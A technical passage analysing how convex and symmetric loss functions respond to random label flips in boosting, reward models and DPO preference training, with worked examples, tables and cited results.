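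The fit avoids this loss by keeping w₁ small. Suppose there are 40 examples, ten copies of each of the four, with one label flipped in each set of ten. At the logistic solution for γ = 0.05, the nine correctly labeled copies of the large-margin example have a pull of about 0.05 each, or 0.46 together, while the flipped copy has a pull of 0.95. The other 30 examples barely make up the difference of 0.49, because their first feature is so small that each has a twentieth as much leverage on w₁ as a copy of the large-margin example.

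With w₁ held down, adjusting w₂ can still lower the puller's loss. This pushes the penalizers to the wrong side, but raises their loss only slightly. The best weights that keep the penalizers off the wrong side have an average loss of 0.5415, compared with 0.5410 at the minimum, so a difference of about a tenth of a percent decides whether half the examples are classified correctly. In the first version of their paper (2008), Long and Servedio describe this as a choice between "a lot of cheap errors and relatively few expensive errors".

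Every qualifying loss fails when γ is small enough. As γ shrinks towards zero, the equation n(w₁) = −6γ·n(v) forces n(w₁) towards zero, so w₁ approaches a fixed value, which is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for the logistic loss and half that for the exponential. The product γw₁ therefore vanishes, and the margins of the other three examples depend only on γw₂. At w₂ = 0 the puller outweighs the two penalizers by five to two, so w₂ grows until the net pulls balance, and by then the penalizers have negative margins. The argument requires the net pull to be positive at zero margin and negative at large margins. Convexity guarantees this because the correct copies lose their pull in the right tail, while the flipped copies never pull less than they did at zero.

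A gentler left tail still helps, most of all when flips are rare. The next table gives the value of γ below which each loss misclassifies the penalizers. It includes the hinge loss because the same equations work for it, even though the theorem doesn't formally cover it.

| Flip rate | Exponential | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.050 | 0.0085 | 0.0043 |
| 10% | 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.052 |

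With 1% flips, the exponential loss fails over a range of γ about six times as wide as the logistic loss does. Under the logistic loss, a flipped example's pull cannot exceed 1, so enough correct examples can outweigh it. When the flip rate ε is small, minimizing the logistic loss classifies all four examples correctly if ε is below about 1.2γ. Long and Servedio left open whether convex boosters can in general tolerate flip rates that depend on γ in this way. Their theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds however small γ is.

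They also showed that two common safeguards, early stopping and L1 regularization, don't prevent boosting from failing. If the four points are rotated so that the bad solution lies along a single feature, the booster reaches it in the first round, so stopping early doesn't help. This depends on boosting choosing one feature and moving as far along it as the loss allows. Gradient descent in small steps from zero first moves in the direction (1 + 3γ, 3γ), which classifies all four examples correctly, and only later drifts to the bad solution. L1 regularization, which limits the sum of the absolute weights, fails on a second data set with examples at (2γ, −γ) and (−γ, 2γ). If the first example is slightly more common, the fit puts all the allowed weight on the first feature and gets the second example wrong.

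The failure also occurs when every feature is yes-or-no. Long and Servedio tested the version with 21 such features and 10% of labels flipped, and the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, whose pull is constant in the left tail.

### Is the linear model to blame?

With 10% flips, the logistic loss of a single example is lowest at a margin of ln 9, where the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%. A model that could set each margin separately would put all four examples there and classify them all correctly. The linear model cannot, because the large-margin example's first feature is at least six times as large as any other example's. Long and Servedio themselves pointed out that a fit that could use any function could give every error the same loss.

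They also noted that some boosters already withstand flips at any rate below ½. These boosters build a *branching program*, which is like a decision tree except that branches can merge. Each weak classifier sends an example down one path or another, and the program predicts from where the example ends up instead of adding up the classifiers' votes.

In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argued that most later papers were wrong to blame the loss. They first extended the theorem to losses that treat the two classes differently. Then they designed a booster, ModaBoost, that can fit several kinds of model with the same convex losses. On Long and Servedio's data, ModaBoost failed with linear classifiers once γ was small enough, but with decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers it reached the best possible prediction at every flip rate they tried. They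 proved the same for branching programs. They published the work in 2023 as *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice*.

The trees' success on this data is not very impressive, because every correct label is positive and a tree that gives every example the same positive score, without splitting at all, is already perfect. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) notes in a footnote that adding a constant term to the linear model would work just as well. In ordinary classification, the constant stops helping if each example is paired with a mirror image that has opposite features and a negative label. The best constant is then zero, and the linear model fails as before. In a reward model, the constant cancels even without this change.

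The general point about model classes still holds despite this objection, but it depends on an assumption that preference data rarely meets. Mansour and colleagues train on the whole domain, with flipped and correct copies of every example in the exact proportions of the flip rate, so a tree can learn that 90% of the labels at a given point are positive. A preference data set often has a single label for each pair. If a very flexible model treats each pair separately, it will fit a flipped label because it has no other labels for that pair. Similar pairs can correct the flip, but a model that relies on them has to accept some of the constraints that hurt the linear classifier. A large network fine-tuned on preferences falls somewhere between the two cases, and neither result establishes where.

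Taking the majority of several labels for each example lowers the flip rate. If each label flips independently 10% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) proves that a linear model fitted to single labels with a convex loss can be "essentially arbitrarily incorrect", even when some linear model predicts as well as possible, and that aggregating labels removes the problem.

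When 10% of the labels are flipped, even a perfectly flexible model has only 90% confidence in its correct answers on the four examples, though the clean labels are unanimous. A loss is *proper* if the true probability is the best prediction, and Reid and Williamson (2010) proved in *Composite Binary Losses* that no convex proper loss keeps its probability estimates unchanged under flips. The Savage loss isn't convex, but it is proper, so a model trained with it also ends up at 90% when 10% of the labels are flipped.

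### Losses whose minimum does not move

Flips leave the best model unchanged if the loss is symmetric, meaning that φ(z) + φ(−z) equals some constant C at every z. The proof takes one line. A flip turns a margin of z into −z, so an example's expected loss under flips is

(1 − ε)φ(z) + εφ(−z) = (1 − ε)φ(z) + ε(C − φ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)φ(z) + εC

The average loss over all examples is the clean loss multiplied by 1 − 2ε, plus a constant. When ε is below ½, the multiplier is positive, so the model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on the noisy labels. This holds for any model, whether or not the flip rate is known. A flipped copy and a correct copy of the same example pull equally hard in opposite directions, and correct copies outnumber flipped ones, so the net pull never changes direction.

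The proof requires the same flip rate for every example. If the rate varies, the loss on examples with higher flip rates gets a smaller multiplier, so those examples count for less and the minimum can move.

Naresh Manwani and P. S. Sastry showed in 2013 that symmetry is enough for a loss to withstand random label flips. Van Rooyen and colleagues later showed a converse, that a loss must be symmetric if flips never change how it ranks any two models, including models that give random scores.

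The sigmoid loss is symmetric but not convex. Van Rooyen and colleagues asked which convex losses are symmetric, and the answer is only straight lines. If φ is convex, then so is φ(−z), its mirror image. Symmetry makes φ(z) equal to C − φ(−z), a constant minus a convex function, which curves the other way. Only a straight line can do both. Apart from scaling and shifting, this leaves one useful loss:

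φ(z) = 1 − z

This loss is called *unhinged* because it is the hinge loss without the cutoff at z = 1. Its values for the two possible labels, 1 − z and 1 + z, always add up to 2. It falls below zero without limit as z grows, which violates the condition that φ approaches 0, so the theorem doesn't apply. A flipped example with a large negative margin still has a high loss, but its correctly labeled copies now have a correspondingly negative loss.

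The loss has no lower bound, so the length of the weight vector must be limited. The best weights within that limit point in the direction of the average example, with each example's features multiplied by its label. On Long and Servedio's four examples, that direction is (1 + 3γ, 3γ). The first weight is always larger than the second, so the penalizers are classified correctly for every γ. Random flips at a rate of 10% shorten the average by a fifth without changing its direction.

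Van Rooyen and colleagues checked this on samples of 800 examples drawn from the same three points and averaged the error over 125 trials. They compared the unhinged loss with the hinge loss and the non-convex t-logistic loss.

| Flip rate | Hinge | t-logistic | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 38% | 22% | 0% |
| 40% | 42% | 22% | 0% |
| 49% | 47% | 39% | 34% |

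Giving up convexity was not enough to protect the t-logistic loss at high flip rates.

Other convex losses can gain the unhinged loss's robustness through strong L2 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. A large penalty keeps every margin near zero, where any smooth loss is almost a straight line. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that the direction of the best weights approaches that of the unhinged solution as the penalty grows. For the hinge loss, the two solutions are identical when the penalty is large enough.

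### The price of a constant pull

A loss can have a bad minimum even if flips don't move it. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) found a data set on which minimizing the unhinged loss misclassifies half the examples even without flips. A quarter of the examples are at (1, 0), a quarter are at (γ, √(1 − γ²)), which is close to (0, 1) for small γ, and half are at (γ, −2γ). All labels are positive, and the weights (1, 0) again classify every example correctly.

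For γ = 0.05, the average example is about (0.29, 0.20). The third group's margin is then 0.05 × 0.29 − 0.10 × 0.20, or about −0.006, so the classifier gets that whole group wrong. The same happens for every γ below 0.0901. Minimizing the logistic or exponential loss on the same clean data would give a perfect classifier.

The right tail of the unhinged loss causes this. The loss has a pull of 1 everywhere, so the examples near (0, 1) keep raising w₂ long after they are classified correctly, and the third group gets no extra weight when it is misclassified. Rafailov and colleagues in effect switched to the unhinged loss when they removed the weight from DPO, and their language models degenerated.

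The weakness also shows up on real data. On one of van Rooyen and colleagues' data sets, the unhinged loss had an error of 19% whether 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels were flipped. The hinge loss's error rose from 5% to 15% to 21%, so the unhinged loss did better only once about 20% of the labels were flipped. On the iris data, by contrast, neither loss made errors on clean labels, and at 40% flips the unhinged loss had an error of 13%, compared with 35% for the hinge loss. Long and Servedio accept that the unhinged loss often does reasonably well on natural data.

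The squared loss has a similar problem. It is convex, and for linear models flips don't change its classifications either. Expanding (1 − z)² gives 1 − 2z + z², and reversing a label changes only the sign of the middle term, so flips at rate ε multiply the best weights by 1 − 2ε and leave every sign the same. But solving the gradient equations for the original four examples shows that the squared loss misclassifies the penalizers whenever γ is below 1/12, with or without flips. Its pull turns negative beyond z = 1, which holds w₁ down even when the large-margin example has the correct label.

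So some convex losses do withstand random flips, in the sense that flips don't change which classifier minimizes them. But none of them is also guaranteed to produce a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists. A symmetric loss that is bounded below can have both properties, at least at its minimum. On linearly separable data, the sigmoid loss approaches its lowest value only as the weights grow along a perfect separator, and by the symmetry argument the same is true with flips. But the sigmoid loss isn't convex, so training may never approach that value.

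The four examples show how training can go wrong with the Savage loss, which also has a floor and a fading left tail. At 10% flips and γ = 0.05, where the exponential and logistic losses both fail, gradient descent from zero on the Savage loss gets all four examples right. At γ = 0.005, the best weights still get all four right, with w₁ at about 440 and an average loss of 0.09. But gradient descent in small steps stops before reaching them, at a local minimum near (2.4, 32) that has an average loss of 0.20 and misclassifies the penalizers.

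One compromise is to flatten the left tail only partly. *Smoothly Giving up* (2023) tests a family of losses that runs from the exponential through the logistic to the sigmoid as a parameter α increases. On breast cancer data, some setting beyond the logistic loss gave higher accuracy on clean test labels at every flip rate above zero. On the 21-feature version of Long and Servedio's data, the results became more variable when α reached 8 or 20, so the paper recommends going past the logistic loss, but not too far.

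## What does each loss learn from a pair on which people disagree?

A linear model fails on Long and Servedio's four examples because it cannot set each margin separately. Suppose the model can give every pair any margin, and a very large number of people label each pair. Then only the loss determines what the model learns from a pair on which people disagree.

### The best margin for a single pair

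Let q be the share of labels that favor response A over response B, and let z be the model's score for A minus its score for B. The average loss on the pair is

q·φ(z) + (1 − q)·φ(−z)

At the minimum, the two groups of labels pull equally hard in opposite directions:

q × pull(z) = (1 − q) × pull(−z)

The expected logistic loss is smallest when q·σ(−z) = (1 − q)·σ(z). Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), this simplifies to σ(z) = q, so the best margin is log(q/(1 − q)), the *log-odds* of q. The model's Bradley-Terry probability then equals the share of labels for A. For the exponential loss, the condition is q·e⁻ᶻ = (1 − q)·eᶻ, and the best margin is half the log-odds. For the squared loss, the condition is q(1 − z) = (1 − q)(1 + z), and the best margin is 2q − 1.

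Under the hinge loss, each label pulls equally hard on the margin z while z is between −1 and 1, so the larger group moves the margin to 1 in its direction, where its pull stops. Under the sigmoid loss, the average loss is q − (2q − 1)σ(z), which keeps falling as z grows whenever q is above ½, so the best margin is infinite even when the majority is slim.

| Loss | Best margin | 51/49 | 60/40 | 95/5 | 99/1 |
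|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ½ log(q/(1 − q)) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 2.30 |
| Logistic | log(q/(1 − q)) | 0.04 | 0.41 | 2.94 | 4.60 |
| Savage | log(q/(1 − q)) | 0.04 | 0.41 | 2.94 | 4.60 |
| Squared | 2q − 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Hinge | 1 towards the majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | infinite towards the majority | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

A model can still learn how people split when the loss's pull fades in the left tail. The Savage loss has such a tail, yet it has the same best margins as the logistic loss. The best margin depends on the ratio of the pull at −z to the pull at z. Under both losses, a label against the model at a margin of 3 pulls about 20 times as hard as a label for it, so the margin settles near 3 when about 20 labels agree for each one that doesn't. Under the sigmoid loss, the two pulls are equal at every margin, so the majority always pulls harder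 in total and the margin never settles.

Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, showed that minimizing a convex loss generally estimates a probability. The hinge loss is an exception, since its best margin indicates only which side has the majority. Nishimori and colleagues likewise separate the exponential, logistic and squared losses, which recover the probability, from the hinge and sigmoid losses, which don't.

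### How flips move the best margin

Now let p be the share of annotators who prefer A, and let ε be the flip rate. A label for A is either an unflipped vote for A or a flipped vote for B, so

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With 10% flips, a 60/40 pair becomes 58/42 and a 95/5 pair becomes 86/14. The best margins change as follows:

| Loss | 60/40, no flips | 60/40, 10% flips | 95/5, no flips | 95/5, 10% flips |
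|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.47 | 0.91 |
| Logistic and Savage | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2.94 | 1.82 |
| Squared | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

Flips shrink the logistic margin by 20% on the contested pair and by 38% on the clear one. They also cap the margin at log 9, or 2.20, even for a unanimous pair, so the margins of clear pairs end up closer together. The gap between a 95/5 pair and a 99/1 pair falls from 1.65 to 0.30.

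In *ROPO* (robust preference optimization), Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) state the same effect in probabilities. They prove that flips shift the preference probability that DPO learns by 2ε times its distance from ½. That comes to 2 percentage points for the 60/40 pair and 9 for the 95/5 pair. Under the squared loss, the margin is proportional to this distance, so flips shrink every margin by a fifth.

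Guessing has the same effect as flipping. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) assumes that a language model comparing two items picks at random with probability α and otherwise chooses A with Bradley-Terry probability p. The chance of choosing A is then α/2 + (1 − α)p, which is the flip formula with ε = α/2. An annotator who guesses on one pair in five therefore has the same effect as a 10% flip rate.

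Flip rates can also differ between the two labels and from pair to pair, as Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) allow in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. This is more dangerous because it can reverse a majority. Suppose 45% of annotators prefer A, and those who prefer B still mark A 40% of the time because A comes from a model with a good reputation. Then q = 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.67, and every loss in the table, including the sigmoid, gives A the higher score.

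Nishimori et al. and Liang et al. both argue that unequal flip rates are equivalent to a single rate, because swapping the two responses also swaps the labels. This is true for an annotator who favors whichever response comes first, if the order is random, because each response then benefits half the time. But the argument fails when the bias depends on the response itself, as in Nishimori et al.'s own example of an annotator who favors GPT-4. Swapping the positions does not remove that bias.

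### Why flips break the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model gives each response one reward, so its margins must add up. If A scores 2 above B and B scores 2 above C, then A scores 4 above C. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) states that, under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of choices add in the same way along any chain of comparisons.

Uniform flips violate the rule. Take the three responses just described, with clean labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly:

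| Comparison | True gap | Share for the better response | Share after 10% flips | Log-odds after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| B against C | 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| A against C | 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 2.05 |

The two small gaps add up to 2.83, but the direct comparison of A with C gives 2.05, so no three rewards can produce all three gaps, even with unlimited data. If the pairs are equally common, minimizing the logistic loss gives compromise gaps of 1.21, 1.21 and 2.43. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but the size of every gap is wrong. A more flexible network would not help as long as it outputs one reward per response.

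A set of rewards can reproduce the choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds around every cycle of comparisons sum to zero (Xing, 2026, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*). Here the log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.78.

Real votes also violate the condition slightly. Xing took 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs among 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time. After a correction for sampling noise, the violation adds roughly 0.001 bits per comparison to the loss. Flips are one possible cause. Xing's explanation is that people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, and pooling votes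 over many prompts and voters can also create cycles.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* tests the rule differently, by comparing a pair's direct log-odds with the value implied by both models' results against shared opponents. Flips can make this indirect value too large, as above, or much too small. If two models' true log-odds against a weak opponent are 4.5 and 4, 10% flips reduce them to 2.10 and 2.05. The indirect value is then 0.06, while the direct comparison gives 0.40.

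### Does every calibrated loss preserve the ranking?

Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks responses correctly is enough for the second stage of RLHF to improve on the reference model, even if it gets the sizes of the rewards wrong. They also claim that a very wide class of losses produces a correct ranking.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) call a loss *classification-calibrated* if its best margin always has the majority's sign. All six losses in the table meet this definition. According to Nishimori and colleagues' theorem, minimizing any calibrated loss ranks all responses correctly if the response with the higher true reward wins more than half of the time and every pair has some chance of appearing in the data. Uniform flips below 50% meet both conditions, so if the theorem were right, they could never change the ranking under any of these losses.

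But the theorem doesn't hold as generally as stated. Its proof takes a result about minimizing over all functions of a pair, where each pair can have its own margin, and applies it to differences between rewards, where the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. This step is valid if a single set of rewards can give every pair its best margin, but often no such set exists.

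Gao and Zhou (2012) had identified this gap in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so maximizing it also means training on score differences. They proved that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a correct ranking in that setting. Their main counterexample is the hinge loss, which would need a margin of exactly 1 on each pair of three items. This is impossible because if the first item scores 1 above the second, and the second scores 1 above the third, then the first scores 2 above the third.

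The same problem arises with preferences, even when no labels are flipped. Suppose 65% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Under Bradley-Terry, 74% then prefer A to C. If all three pairs are equally common, the hinge loss is lowest when A's reward is 1 above B's and B's reward equals C's, even though most people prefer B to C. Raising A and B together would lower the loss on the B–C pair by 0.2 per unit, but it would raise the loss on the A–C pair by 0.26 per unit, because that pair's margin is already at its best value of 1.

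The logistic loss ranks responses correctly on clean Bradley-Terry labels because the true rewards give every pair its best margin, but flipped labels remove that guarantee. For example, say four responses have true rewards of 4.5 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D, and 10% of labels are flipped. People mostly compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. The A-D comparison places A 2.10 above D, while the B-C and C-D comparisons together place B 2.83 above D, so B outranks A. If each of the other three pairs is a tenth as common as these, the fitted rewards are 2.37 for A and 2.55 for B, which is still the wrong order. The correct order returns once the other pairs are about a fifth as common.

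This example depends on some pairs being compared more often than others. The logistic fit adjusts the rewards until each response's predicted number of wins matches the number in the data. If every pair is equally common, a response with more wins always gets a higher reward. Flipping labels at a uniform rate then shrinks all differences in wins by the same factor, so the order of the rewards doesn't change.

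Distortions that vary between pairs can reverse the order even when the majority is correct on every pair. In an example from Xing, A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because people notice C's flaws more easily when they read it next to B. B therefore wins 1.28 comparisons for every 1.20 that A wins, and the logistic loss gives B a higher reward (1.11) than A (0.98).

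Other ranking theorems need more structure than calibration. Gao and Zhou proved that a convex loss ranks correctly for AUC if it is differentiable, never rises, and slopes downward at zero, as the exponential and logistic losses do. In their setting, each item is separately positive or negative with its own probability, and every pair joins a positive item to a negative one, so the log-odds of the pairs add up automatically. For more general preference data, *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) proves that many common convex losses can rank wrongly even when the noise is low and the correct ranking is easy to find.

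Nishimori and colleagues' conclusion does hold for the sigmoid loss, which they recommend. Multiplying the true rewards by a large number pushes every margin towards infinity in the majority's direction, so all pairs approach their best margins together, with or without uniform flips. The same argument works for the ramp loss, a symmetric loss made of straight lines, for which any margin of 1 or more is best. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that both losses also rank correctly for AUC.

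It is hard to say how often a wrong ranking would occur in language-model training. UltraFeedback, a standard preference data set, began with four responses to each prompt, which allows chains like the ones above. Its popular binarized version keeps only two per prompt, so each response appears in a single comparison, and a fully flexible model could give every pair its best margin. But in a real network, responses to different prompts share features, so changing the margin for one pair can change the margins for others.

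### Resisting flips or recording disagreement

The same property that makes the sigmoid loss resistant to flips also makes it discard the size of the majority. The argument that symmetric losses withstand flips also applies to real disagreement, which multiplies the loss curve by 2q − 1 and adds a constant. Neither change moves the lowest point as long as q stays above ½, so a 51/49 pair and a 99/1 pair have the same best margin. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses preserve only the ranking, and they cite *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) for the general result that no symmetric loss recovers the probability.

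No loss can distinguish flipped labels from real disagreement using one pair's labels alone. If a share ε of the labels on a unanimous pair is flipped, the share still favoring the preferred response is q = 1 − ε. As ε rises from 0 to ½, q takes every value from 1 down to ½. A loss whose best margin never changes under flips must therefore have the same best margin at all of these values, even when they come from real disagreement. A pair with 58% of its labels for A could be a 60/40 pair with 10% flips, a 58/42 pair with none, or a unanimous pair with 42%. A developer who knows the flip rate can solve for p, the share before flips, and some preference losses include this correction, but the flip rate can't be determined from the labels on a single pair.

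The two pairs do differ in the size of their expected gradients. Under a symmetric loss, the expected gradient at any given margin is proportional to 2q − 1, so it is 49 times as large for the 99/1 pair as for the 51/49 pair. If training stops early, the contested pair's margin may have changed very little. If the two pairs pull the same parameters in opposite directions, the clear pair has far more influence.

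Liang and colleagues combine the sigmoid loss with the logistic loss, partly because the logistic loss's "softer" probabilities "could potentially avoid discrimination against minorities by LLMs". Their main experiments measure win rates as judged by GPT-4, which can't confirm this. The logistic part is also small, with one-fourteenth the weight of the sigmoid loss in their main setting. Solving for the best margin shows that the combination turns a 60/40 split into a probability of 88% and a 51/49 split into 58%.

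*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generation, treats minority preferences as something to correct, and counts noisy labels as one kind of minority preference. Its method estimates which label agrees better with the general public and reduces the influence of the others. This is clearly right when a label comes from a slip of the mouse, but it would also remove the taste of the four readers in ten who prefer the second goldfish poem.

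The logistic loss protects minorities less than its best margin suggests, because DPO divides the margin by β when it turns rewards into response probabilities. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the trained model's odds of writing A instead of B are exp(z/β), where z is the margin. With β = 1, a model trained on a 60/40 pair writes A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, which Nishimori and colleagues use throughout their language-model experiments, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes B less than 2% of the time although 40% of people prefer it. The choice of loss matters much more on a 51/49 pair. With the same β, a model at the logistic optimum still writes B 40% of the time, while a model at the sigmoid optimum never does.

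Annotators can split almost evenly even when one response is much better. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. In Xing's model, the log-odds that annotators prefer the better response equal the reward difference multiplied by the attention they pay to it. A difference of 4 with a multiplier of 0.1 gives log-odds of 0.4, or almost exactly a 60/40 split. A difference of 0.4 with full attention gives the same split, so labels alone cannot distinguish the two cases. In the first case, the sigmoid loss correctly turns a slim majority into a firm preference, and the logistic loss underrates a serious error.

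All of these optima assume enough labels to know which side has the majority. Xing shows that any method needs at least 20 independent labels to identify the majority on a 60/40 pair with at most a 5% chance of error. With 10% flips, the minimum rises to 32. So although uniform flips don't move the sigmoid loss's best margin, they make the right direction harder to find, especially when each pair has only one label.

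## How does the pull of a wrong label change during training?

If training runs long enough on enough labels, the margins end at their best values. Along the way, a wrong label's pull can rise and fall. DPO starts with every margin at zero, so every label has the same pull at first, whatever the loss. If 10% of the labels are wrong, they supply 10% of the total pull at that point.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, write out the training steps for a simplified DPO model in which each response has fixed features and training adjusts one vector of coefficients. The first step follows the average over all pairs of δ, the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. Later steps weight each pair's δ by an amount that shrinks as that pair's margin grows. All six losses would give a first step in the same direction, which the unhinged loss follows throughout.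 As with the unhinged loss, random flips on average shorten the first step without changing its direction.

### While margins are small

Tang and colleagues show that smooth losses stay alike for a while. Write ρ for the difference between the two log-probability ratios, so that z = βρ. Near zero, the loss is approximately

φ(βρ) ≈ φ(0) + φ′(0)·βρ + ½φ″(0)·β²ρ²

The middle term favors raising the chosen response above the rejected one. The last term penalizes movement away from the reference model in either direction, so it is the same whether the label is right or wrong. Completing the square turns the sum into a squared loss, with β multiplied by the curvature φ″(0) and divided by the pull at zero.

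That factor is 1 for the exponential loss and ½ for the logistic and Savage losses. It is 0 for the sigmoid loss, so that loss is nearly a straight line around zero and has no such penalty there. The expansion doesn't cover the hinge loss because of its kink, but that loss is exactly a straight line below z = 1.

The approximation is good for the logistic loss up to margins of about 1 in absolute value. At z = −1 it gives a pull of 0.75, and the true value is 0.73. At z = −3 it gives 1.25, but the true value is 0.95.

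β determines how far the language model moves before it leaves this region. A margin of 1 requires ρ = 1 when β is 1, but ρ = 10 when β is 0.1. Margins also start out more slowly when β is small. In plain gradient descent, a step changes ρ in proportion to β and z in proportion to β², so dividing β by ten slows the first change in the margins by a factor of a hundred. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam largely cancel the overall size of the gradient, which brings the factor closer to ten.

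Tang and colleagues' summarization experiments partly fit this picture. At small β, their models drifted about equally far from the reference under every loss. At large β, the squared loss and its truncated variant kept the model closest. But the expansion predicts that the logistic loss needs twice the squared loss's β and that the exponential loss needs the same β. In the experiments, most of the other losses did best at about ten times the squared loss's β. The right tail, which the expansion leaves out, probably explains the rest of the difference.

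### Ten wrong labels in a hundred

Suppose a data set has 100 pairs of responses, 10 of them with flipped labels, and the model scores the better response m higher than the worse one on every pair. The margin is then m on the correctly labeled pairs and −m on the flipped ones. The table gives the flipped pairs' share of the total pull.

| Loss | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
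| Exponential | 10% | 45% | 86% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Logistic | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 94% |
| Savage | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 94% |
| Hinge | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sigmoid | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

(The squared loss doesn't fit in the table. Beyond m = 1 its correct labels have a negative pull, so they lower the scores together with the flipped ones.)

The flipped pairs' share of the total pull depends on the ratio of the pull at −m to the pull at m. This ratio is e²ᵐ for the exponential loss, eᵐ for the logistic and Savage losses, and 1 for the sigmoid loss. The Savage loss's left tail fades, but its right tail fades faster, so the flipped pairs' share is as large as under the logistic loss. The fading left tail does reduce the total pull. At m = 3, the 100 pairs together pull 5% as hard as at the start under the Savage loss, 28% as hard under the logistic loss,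 and twice as hard under the exponential loss.

If all the pairs depend on the same features, the flipped labels lower the scores and the correct ones raise them. Under the logistic loss at m = 3, the flipped labels pull down with a total of 9.5 and the correct ones pull up with 4.3. The two pulls balance at the best margin for a unanimous pair with 10% flips, which is 2.20 for the logistic loss and 1.10 for the exponential loss. A model that learned only from these 100 pairs through a single shared feature would therefore never reach 3. If it had already reached 3 by training on a cleaner data set, these labels would lower its scores. Under the sigmoid loss, the scores would keep rising.

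Liang and colleagues warn that DPO's weighting can amplify wrong labels in this way. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise argue that mislabeled pairs tend to receive DPO's strongest updates if the reference model is decent. But a decent reference model isn't enough, because DPO measures the margin relative to that model. A mislabeled pair's margin therefore starts at zero even if the reference model strongly prefers the right response. The pair's pull rises only when training on other pairs moves the model further against the label.

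### What one flip changes

Take a pair whose correct label has a margin of z. That label contributes pull(z)·∇z to the training step. After a flip, the margin is −z and the direction reverses, so the contribution becomes −pull(−z)·∇z. The flip has changed the step by

[pull(z) + pull(−z)] · ∇z

| Loss | pull(z) + pull(−z) | z = 0 | z = 3 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ | 2 | 20.1 | 148 |
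| Squared | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | 2 for margins within 1 of zero, then 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid and Savage | 2σ(z)σ(−z) | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.013 |

For the logistic loss, the sum is σ(−z) + σ(z), which is always 1, so flipping a label changes the gradient by the same amount whether the model is undecided or certain. At z = 0, half of that change comes from removing the correct label's pull and half from adding the wrong label's pull. At z = 3, the wrong label's pull accounts for 95% of the change.

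*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this property for *log-linear* models, in which a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. In these models ∇z is constant too, so a flip shifts the gradient by β times the difference in features between the two responses, whatever the parameters are. An attacker or defender who knows the features can therefore work out before training which flips would shift the gradient most. In a neural network ∇z changes during training, and only the factor of 1 stays fixed.

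The constant also gives a simple way to think about random flips. For the logistic loss, φ(−z) = φ(z) + z, so the expected loss at flip rate ε is

(1 − ε)φ(z) + εφ(−z) = φ(z) + εz

Under the logistic loss, flipping 10% of the labels has the same expected effect as keeping them all correct and adding a penalty of 0.1z to each pair, which pushes z down with a constant force of 0.1. A correct label pulls z up with a force of 0.5 at the start of training. This pull falls to 0.1 at z = 2.20, where it equals the penalty, and to 0.047 at z = 3, less than half the penalty. Wrong labels therefore matter more as z grows because the pull of the correct labels weakens. Under the exponential loss, the pull of the wrong labels also grows without limit.

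### Does gradient clipping help?

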